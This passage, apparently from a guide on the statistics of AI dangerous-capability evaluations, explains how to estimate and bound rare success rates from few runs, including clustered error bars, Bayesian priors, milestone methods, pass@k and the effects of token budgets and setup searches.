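Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 100 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent trials. The table shows other ways of arranging 100 runs.

| Arrangement of 100 runs | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.75 |
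|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 45 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 27 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 tasks, 20 runs each | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Adding runs can never make *n* tasks worth more than *n*/ρ independent trials. For five tasks at ρ = 0.5, the limit is ten. The same limit applies when medical researchers recruit patients through a fixed number of clusters, such as clinics. In an example from *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, researchers with 14 clusters and a ρ of 0.15 cannot estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points, however many patients they recruit in each cluster.

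Tasks can also resemble one another because they come from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites school maths questions from templates. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time and measured how much the score varied between draws. With 100 different templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

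The problem is much smaller when the sources differ less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, and ρ between tasks from the same repository was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

### Why the corrected count is only approximate

Qiu's results also show that the simple formula can be too low or too high. On GSM-Symbolic, it predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. On SWE-bench, it predicted a factor of 1.57 for taking all 40 tasks from one repository, but the measured factor was 1.16. The formula assumes an unlimited number of sources, but these tests used a large share of a small pool. When Qiu accounted for the size of the pool, the GSM-Symbolic prediction was almost exact.

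A test with few tasks also provides little information about ρ. Statisticians often estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups from the data, but when Qiu did this with two repositories, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 53 percent of the time. With one repository, the intervals never contained it, because one group contains no information about differences between groups. Results from other systems can provide this information. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one.

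The design effect also corrects only the variance of the average, but an upper bound depends on the whole distribution of success rates. This matters most when a model never succeeds. If it fails ten runs on each of ten tasks, the upper bound on its average success rate across tasks of that kind depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the 100 failures.

| Treatment of the 100 failures | Upper bound on the average success rate |
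|---|---|
| 100 independent trials | 3% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 | 10% |
| Corrected count of 18 trials | 15% |
| Ten trials, one per task | 26% |

A beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and treats the runs of a task as independent trials at that rate. The evaluator estimates the curve's average and spread together from the number of successes on each task. This is better than correcting the trial count because it uses the pattern of results across tasks and includes the uncertainty about the spread in the final range.

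But the statistical model's bound still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose instead that about three quarters of the tasks are impossible for the AI and it succeeds 57 percent of the time on the rest. Then ρ is again 0.5, but the upper bound is 15 percent instead of 10. A hundred failures can't show which shape is right, or even what ρ is. The 26 percent bound holds for any shape and any ρ, as long as the ten tasks are a random sample of the kind of task in question. Hand-built tests of dangerous capabilities are rarely random samples, and none of these methods corrects for that.

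### Error bars for small evaluations

Miller's 2024 article was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI evaluation. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population and recommends error bars based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For related questions, he recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the error bar according to how similar the results within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. Miller also recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question before computing the error, because counting each answer as a separate observation would overstate the evidence.

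Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that bell-curve error bars work for thousands of questions but not for a few hundred or fewer. When a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, the error bar can extend above 100 percent or below 0. In their simulations, 95 percent intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. If a model's true rate is 10 percent, the interval from a ten-run test contains it only 65 percent of the time, mostly because ten failures produce an interval of zero width.

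Clustered standard errors did not fix the problem in small samples. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well in small samples.

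Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true success rates from the same distribution that those methods used as a prior. They also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the bell-curve ones. But a Bayesian interval can still miss the true rate when successes are rare. After ten failures, a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 28 percent. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would almost always fail all ten times, and the interval would then exclude its true rate. To claim that a capability is absent, an evaluator should use a one-sided upper bound instead.

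### Fixed benchmarks and wider claims

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. It separates two quantities an evaluator might make claims about. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. In the example of five hacking tasks, 100 runs measure benchmark accuracy well, at close to 40 percent, but generalized accuracy could still be almost anything.

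NIST's *New Report*, which summarises an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark (benchmark accuracy) without differing significantly on the wider class of questions (generalized accuracy). A common error bar, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Readers can't tell whether an error bar is right unless the evaluator says which accuracy it is for.

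Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. The simplest such model sets the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates from the data. This method requires more assumptions than averaging scores, but it gives narrower intervals when they hold, and the evaluator can partly check them.

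The method also shows where extra runs would help. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On Penguins, results varied less across runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator could therefore learn more from new questions on Penguins and from repeated runs on Formal Fallacies.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also invited comments, until March 31, 2026, on AI 800-2, its draft guidance on running benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. A model that always fails the same tasks can have the same average score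 as one that fails different tasks each time, but only the first has weaknesses that a developer can identify and work around. Repeated runs can distinguish the two, which is a reason to do them even when new tasks would measure the average more precisely.

### HiBayES

AISI's HiBayES is a Bayesian framework and software package for data with several levels, such as runs within tasks within subject areas. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it as suitable even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It relies on partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, most strongly when the group has little data.

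One of their examples uses 11,650 results from four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with nominally ten runs per task and model. The aim was to learn whether more reasoning effort improves performance. The analysis goes through these steps:

1. Look at the results and choose a distribution that could have produced them. On most GAIA tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, which suggested a beta-binomial distribution instead of a plain binomial one.
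2. Write down what affects the success rate (here the model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort) and choose a prior for each effect.
3. Simulate results from the priors alone and change any prior that produces implausible results.
4. Fit the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data and the priors.
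5. Check that separate chains of draws agree and that the fitted model can reproduce the main features of the data.
6. Fit simpler alternatives and compare how well each should predict new data.
7. Report the estimates with ranges that contain 95 percent of the plausible values.

The beta-binomial model predicted better than both a binomial version and a version that left out reasoning effort. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every difficulty level. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

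This example has little data per task but thousands of results overall, so each task's estimate could borrow from many others. An evaluator with only 15 runs and no related results can't do this, so the prior has a large influence. A Beta(1, *b*) prior has the same effect on the upper bound as *b* extra failures. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), ten observed failures count as 11 failures and the bound is 24 percent. With Beta(1, 9), which has a mean success rate of 10 percent, the same ten count as 19 failures and the bound is 15 percent. After 300 failures, both priors give a bound of about 1 percent.

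Priors on the spread between groups are harder to judge and can matter even more. In another example, Luettgau and colleagues compare a model's coding and reasoning scores using a prior that puts the standard deviation between the two areas at around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. That amounts to 2 or 3 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. They had 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, enough to override the prior, and estimated scores of 47 percent for coding and 84 percent for reasoning.

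With ten answers per area, the choice of prior would have largely determined the estimates. Each area's estimate moves only about 2 percent of the way from the shared average towards that area's own result if the spread is 0.1, but about 70 percent if the spread is 1. Luettgau and colleagues state their priors and recommend checking them by simulation, but they do not report how their results change under other priors. In a small evaluation, the analyst should repeat the analysis with a few reasonable priors and report the range of answers. A safety conclusion that holds under only one of them depends on the choice of prior rather than on the test results.

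### Splitting a fixed budget

When a claim is about a kind of task, a run on a new task reduces uncertainty more than another run on an old one. If the total number of runs is fixed, adding tasks lowers the first term of the variance formula and leaves the second unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 runs on each of ten. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, so its allocation method added questions first.

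This assumes that new tasks are free, and realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive to build. If building a task costs as much as *C* runs, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

*m* = √(*C*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

runs per task. At ρ = 0.5, a task that costs as much as 100 runs justifies ten runs. Zero Energy took AISI months to build and surely cost more than 100 runs, so running each model about a dozen times on it was reasonable.

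Running every task only once also has drawbacks. Suppose a model's average success rate is 10 percent. It might succeed 10 percent of the time on every task, or always succeed on a tenth of them and never on the rest. Running each task once would not distinguish these cases, but an attacker with 30 attempts per task would complete 96 percent of the tasks in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

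A few repeats also help when the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a limit of 1,100 runs in total. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then used the disagreements between paired runs to judge how much the unobserved runs could change the score. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, and the median reduction was 31 percent.

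How to divide a budget therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about one task, the evaluator should use all the runs on that task. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator should cover every task and then add repeats. For a claim about a kind of task, the evaluator should draw on as many tasks and sources as possible and use about a fifth of the runs for repeats, the share that Cheng and colleagues used. If tasks run out, the evaluator can add runs evenly up to the number the square-root formula gives and then spend the remaining money on new tasks. With 40 tasks, 200 runs and ρ = 0.5, for example, the runs are worth 67 independent trials. Doubling the runs to 400 raises that to 73, while spreading the original 200 over 60 tasks raises it to 92.

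## Estimating success on long tasks that models almost never complete

Counting successes is impractical when a run takes hours and succeeds once in 10,000 times. The evaluator would need 10,000 runs on average to see one success, and about 30,000 straight failures to rule that rate out. At the median cost and length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million and take more than 17 years if done one after another.

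Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an approach that needs fewer runs in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first count successes over full runs, which they call the end-to-end method. If the model never succeeds, they split the task into milestones and measure each one separately. If the model can't get past a milestone, a human expert helps it, and they lower the estimated success rate to account for the help.

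### Multiplying milestones

A milestone is a subtask that marks progress through the task. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones could be downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone from a prepared state in which the earlier work is already done. If the model can finish only by passing every milestone in order, its chance of finishing is the product of the conditional success rates:

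P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × P(M₃ after M₁ and M₂)

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times at each of three milestones. The relative standard error of each rate is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of runs. The squares of these errors add up to roughly the squared relative standard error of the three rates' product.

| Milestone | Successes in 100 runs | Estimated rate | Relative standard error |
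|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 5% | 44% |
| Whole task | not run | 0.1% | 57% |

The 95 percent range for the success rate on the whole task is about 0.03 to 0.3 percent. That is wide, but if each milestone takes a third of a full run, the 300 partial runs add up to only 100 full runs. Running the full task 100 times would produce no successes 90 percent of the time. Reaching the same precision by counting successes in full runs would take about 3,100 of them.

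Random errors in the three rates partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound. If the prepared states lower the measured success rate at every milestone by a fifth, the estimate for completing all three is about half the true rate. With ten milestones, it would be about a tenth of the true rate.

The product of the milestone success rates is zero if the model fails every run at any milestone, so Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors. On a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound below one in 2,700 on the chance of finishing the task in one run.

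Forty failures can support such a low bound only because the calculation multiplies the four rates. According to an older result in reliability testing, cited in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), splitting the task gives no tighter a bound than the same number of full runs if the milestone results can depend on one another in any way. Forty failed full runs give an upper bound of about 9 percent at 97.5 percent confidence.

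### Charging for expert help

In the expert best-of-N method, the evaluator samples *N* possible continuations each time the model has to act, and ranks them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. The expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. If it is number *i* on the list, the help counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Picking the first continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. If the expert picks the first continuation in two steps and the third in the last step, the help totals 5.6 bits and the estimated success rate is 1/48, or about 2 percent.

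This method counts too many bits for easy steps. Each choice the expert makes adds a full bit and halves the estimated success rate, even if every continuation on the list would work. Ten steps that the model always gets right would therefore lower the estimate by a factor of 1,024 without making the task any harder. Because two tasks with the same number of bits can have very different success rates, no formula can convert bits into a success rate.

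### How the estimates compared with real success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that models complete often enough for the estimates to be checked. The tasks, mostly from GAIA, involved using a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and maths problems. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depend on each other in sequence, which should favour the milestone method. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times, using GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5-turbo for some easier tasks.

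Idealised grading counted a full run as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The milestone estimates were good under this grading, and the real success rate fell outside the 97.5 percent interval on only one task. Outcome grading counted only the final answer, which is all that would matter to an attacker. The real rate then fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time.

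Some of these misses were large. On a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the estimate was 39 percent and the real rate was 79 percent. On a problem about quantities of freon, the estimate was 56 percent and the real rate was 91 percent. Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points. Chance could explain those two, since the real rates were themselves estimated from only 100 runs.

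Only one task had a real success rate below 20 percent, so the test gives little evidence about how well the method estimates the rare successes it is meant for. The result on that task isn't encouraging, because the method estimated a success rate of 0.1 percent and the model got the right final answer in 3 percent of runs.

Expert best-of-N did worse. It underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. In one task, the model had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The model succeeded in 96 percent of runs, but the estimate was 0.4 percent, which is about the chance of passing eight steps in a row with a 50 percent chance at each.

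Both methods made models look safer than they were, and Højmark and colleagues consider expert best-of-N unreliable for safety decisions. I would treat a milestone result as only a rough lower estimate, unless the task has only one route.

### Other routes and linked milestones

Most of the milestone method's errors arise because models can solve tasks by routes the milestones don't cover. A model may do the steps in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate answer. In one task the milestones were based on a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The method gives no credit for such solutions. The Bitcoin wallet task has few alternative routes, but someone fixing a large program can usually start with any of several bugs, and more complex tasks allow a wider range of routes.

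Milestones can also depend on each other in ways that tests from a prepared state miss. Suppose a model chooses a good plan in 10 percent of runs, always passes all four milestones with that plan, and never passes any without it. Its true success rate is 10 percent. If the model has to choose a plan again for each milestone test, it passes each one 10 percent of the time, and multiplying the four rates gives an estimate of 0.01 percent.

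The dependence can also go the other way, when a model passes an early milestone with poor work that makes the next one harder. Starting the next milestone from a perfect human-written solution then makes it look too easy. Højmark and colleagues instead started later milestones from the model's own successful attempts where they could, but this caused the one failure under idealised grading. Only 7 of 100 runs had passed the task's first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the estimate was 0.1 percent when the real rate was 1 percent. Starting from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3 percent. The 100 runs of the next milestone also shared only seven starting points, so they gave much less information than 100 independent trials.

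### When an attacker keeps the progress

A persistent attacker's chance of success depends on how much progress is lost after each failure, as well as on the success rate per run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1 percent. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. If each failure sends the model back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by an exhaustive computer calculation. If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10.

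The gap arises because an attacker who starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one who keeps the progress needs only four successes in total. If the success rate *p* at each of four milestones is small, the probability of succeeding within *B* attempts is about *Bp*⁴ for the attacker who starts over and (*Bp*)⁴/24 for the one who keeps the progress. The first formula fits better when defenders throw a hacker out after every mistake, and the second when the hacker keeps a foothold in the network after a failed step.

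Whether progress survives a failure also affects how many runs an evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this requires about 1,200 failures and no successes if every failure resets progress, and about 16 million if progress survives. Both numbers assume that the prepared states are no harder than the ones a model would reach by itself, that there is no other route to completing the task, and that no shared cause links the attempts. The evaluator can't check these assumptions from the test runs.

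### Copying the promising runs

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods for rare events from physics and engineering, in particular weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have since built a version for language models. It works as follows:

1. Start a fixed number of responses and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
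2. Let the model extend each response to a checkpoint.
3. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity as one signal.
4. Copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number. Share each group's total weight among its new members.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that produced the event.

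Suppose 2 of 100 responses look promising at a checkpoint. The method makes 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.04 percent, and keeps 50 of the others, each with a weight of 1.96 percent. If five of the copies succeed and nothing else does, the estimated success rate is 0.2 percent.

Unlike a product of milestones, this estimate counts success by any route. Liu and colleagues prove that it is right on average however the responses are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. The estimate from a single test can still be misleading. One success among the unpromising responses would have raised the estimate by almost 2 percentage points, and if no response succeeds, the estimate is zero even when the true rate is not.

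Liu and colleagues tested the method on single responses, such as stories that turn toxic. On an agent task, each copied run would need its own version of every file, program and server the model had touched. That seems feasible in a simulated network, but expensive, and someone would have to judge which half-finished attacks look promising. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also estimates a small probability by multiplying larger ones, but it applies to rare outputs over many prompts.

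### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator who does have some successes may want to know how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Putting the observed rate into the repeated-attempts formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead takes all possible groups of *k* runs out of the *n* observed, and calculates the share that contain at least one of the *s* successes:

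pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With one success in 20 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 50 percent, because half of all groups of ten include the successful run. The repeated-attempts formula gives 40 percent.

The estimator requires at least *k* runs per task to estimate the chance of success within *k* attempts, so 20 runs can't provide an estimate for 1,000 attempts. With exactly *k* runs, the estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

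#### Why the average rises slowly

When tasks vary in difficulty, their average success rate rises more slowly than the repeated-attempts formula predicts, as with the software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys*. Suppose five tasks have success rates of 50, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, which average 12.2 percent.

| Attempts per task | Average over the five tasks | If every task had a 12.2% rate |
|---|---|---|
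| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 73% |
| 100 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |

Nearly all of the initial average comes from the two easiest tasks, which the model soon solves. After that, the average can rise only as fast as the model solves the hard tasks.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern on 128 maths problems. For each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. Across all the problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after *k* attempts fell only as a power law, roughly *k*^(−*b*). They proved that this happens when the density of single-attempt success rates, *p*, is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero, so the hardest problems determine the long-run curve. If success rates are spread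 evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts.

#### What a small sample hides

A small sample contains almost no information about the hardest problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, drew at least 16,384 answers per problem from each model they tested, and up to 32,768 when that produced fewer than ten successes. They warn that a success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero in *n* samples.

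If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, 95 percent of 100-run tests would record no successes, but someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once. With 16,384 samples, an evaluator would expect about eight successes and would almost never see none.

Measuring only single attempts also gave a misleading picture of progress. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fitted trend for one attempt levelled off at a success rate of about 14 percent, however much computing power went into training. With 100 attempts per problem, this limit practically disappeared. On MATH, a harder set, part of the limit remained even with 10,000 attempts. All the models came from Pythia, a family of small open models, so these values may not apply to other models.

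Sampling the GSM8K answers alone cost more than $112,000, even though the models were small and the answers short.

Extrapolating takes fewer runs, but the estimate depends on the method. Kazdan and colleagues found that fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. The points on the line aren't independent because they all come from the same runs, and the curve's slope may differ between small and large *k*. Kazdan and colleagues got better predictions by fitting a beta-binomial model and giving each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far.

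Suppose a model fails all ten runs on each of seven tasks. If its true success rate on every task were 1 percent, this would happen 49 percent of the time. If the tasks were impossible for it, this would always happen. With 300 attempts per task, the model would have about a 95 percent chance of solving each task at least once in the first case, and no chance in the second. Ten runs per task can't reliably distinguish the two cases, so the estimate for 300 attempts again depends on the assumed shape of the beta-binomial curve.

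### When partial progress is fair evidence

Many evaluators report how far a model got as well as whether it finished. Partial progress can provide a warning long before the first success. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model passes each with the same probability, and a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% |
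| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would probably miss an increase in the success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent in ten runs, even though the average number of steps completed would more than double. Partial progress is therefore fair evidence for comparing two versions of a model on the same task, provided that the steps, starting point and budget stay the same.

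The average number of steps a model completes is weak evidence of its chance of finishing. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. A model with a 97.6 percent chance of passing each step would have the same average and would finish 46 percent of its runs. A model that always got stuck after step 22 would also have that average but would never finish. The evaluator should report where each run stopped, because runs that all end at the same step suggest a missing skill, while runs that end at many different steps suggest occasional mistakes that more attempts could overcome.

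Like a milestone estimate, a low score can mislead because the model may be making progress by a route that the scoring ignores. A high score can come from completing many easy steps that precede a very hard one. Each step also needs checks as strict as those for the final result, or the model may get credit for work that only looks finished.

Partial results are most useful for showing that a model lacks a capability when the task has one unavoidable step. The evaluator can test that step alone, from a starting point at least as favourable as any the model would reach unaided. If the model fails all of 299 such runs, each with as much time and as many retries as a full run would allow, its success rate on the whole task is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This doesn't require multiplying success rates for separate steps or assuming that the other steps are independent, but someone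 who knows the field has to confirm that the step is unavoidable.

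## Getting a model's best performance from few runs

Every success rate so far applies to one prompt, one set of tools and one token budget. Changing any of these can change the rate for the same model, and more runs with a weak setup only give a more precise estimate of that setup's rate.

Suppose a hacking task takes a model at least 10 million tokens, but the evaluator stops each run at 2 million. All 250 runs fail, which puts the success rate below 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only for runs capped at 2 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, the model might succeed 30 percent of the time. At that rate, ten runs would have a 97 percent chance of showing at least one success, and they would use no more tokens in total than the 250 shorter runs.

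Evaluators therefore work on elicitation before they start the counted trials. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, choosing the best of several responses and having several copies criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques matched the performance gain from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, describes a 2024 METR result in which elicitation affected performance on certain agentic tasks much more than the model version did. It argues that a capability claim that leaves out the setup is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model.

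### Token budgets

Raising the token budget is often the simplest way to improve a model's performance. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The models failed about 8 percent of AISI's tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens but solved them with a cap of 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, or about 5 percentage points more per doubling. At the 50 million cap, the average run cost around $10, so ten runs of a task cost about $100.

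A low token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a hacking task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the best models' success rate fell below 80 percent. The estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap hides some of the progress between versions.

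The gains vary a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and averaged the change over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
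| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only slightly, perhaps because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed with 600 times as many tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. A test of dangerous capabilities should give the model the feedback a real attacker would have. That feedback is usually better in hacking than in biology.

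One batch of runs at the highest token cap can provide the success rate at every lower cap, as long as the logs record how many tokens each success took. If two of ten runs succeed, one after 8 million tokens and the other after 35 million, the observed rate is 10 percent at 10 million tokens and 20 percent at 50 million. This assumes the model doesn't adjust its pace to the cap. If the rate is still rising at the highest cap, the model could probably do better with more tokens.

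AISI suggests choosing the cap on run length that gives the lowest cost per success. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. This cap suits a test of what a cost-conscious attacker could do. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires a higher cap, because some attackers would pay for longer runs.

### Why the best of many setups looks too good

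Searching for a good setup can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty setups with five runs each, and all twenty have a true success rate of 10 percent. The best setup would score at least 2 out of 5 in 82 percent of such searches and at least 3 out of 5 in 16 percent. Its score would average 40 percent, four times the true rate. A setup chosen in advance would score 3 out of 5 or better less than 1 percent of the time, so the usual confidence bounds don't apply to the best setup found by a search.

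The table shows the average score of the best setup when every setup has a true rate of 10 percent.

| Runs per setup | Best of 5 setups | Best of 20 setups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 24% |
| 100 | 14% | 16% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the inflation of the winner's score from regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. A search with five runs per setup does badly on both. If one of the twenty setups has a true rate of 30 percent and the others 10 percent, the search picks the best one only 30 percent of the time, assuming it breaks ties at random. With 20 runs per setup, that rises to 69 percent.

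Finding the best setup usually takes fewer runs if evaluators drop the worst setups early and use the remaining runs on the others. If the model almost never succeeds, the number of steps it completes is a better way to compare setups than the number of successes.

Trying many setups doesn't weaken the claim that a model can do a task at all, since one genuine success with any of them is enough. McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it at least twice in five runs. This excludes lucky successes, but a model with a 20 percent success rate would fall short 74 percent of the time, so the standard is better for tracking progress than for detecting danger.

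When every run in a search fails, the total number of failures overstates the evidence that the model lacks the capability. Twenty setups that fail five times each produce 100 failures, but five failures are compatible with a setup having a success rate of up to 45 percent. A setup with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail all five runs 17 percent of the time.

#### How large the inflation is in practice

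Some published results report the best setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives success rates on one of its test suites for whichever scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools) did best. This is reasonable because attackers can try several scaffolds too. But if the same runs are used to pick the best scaffold and to score it, the score will tend to be too high.

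In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two automatic methods to find better prompts for eleven open models, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The highest of those scores was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. With random search, the simpler method, the highest score correctly indicated in only 36 of 88 cases whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

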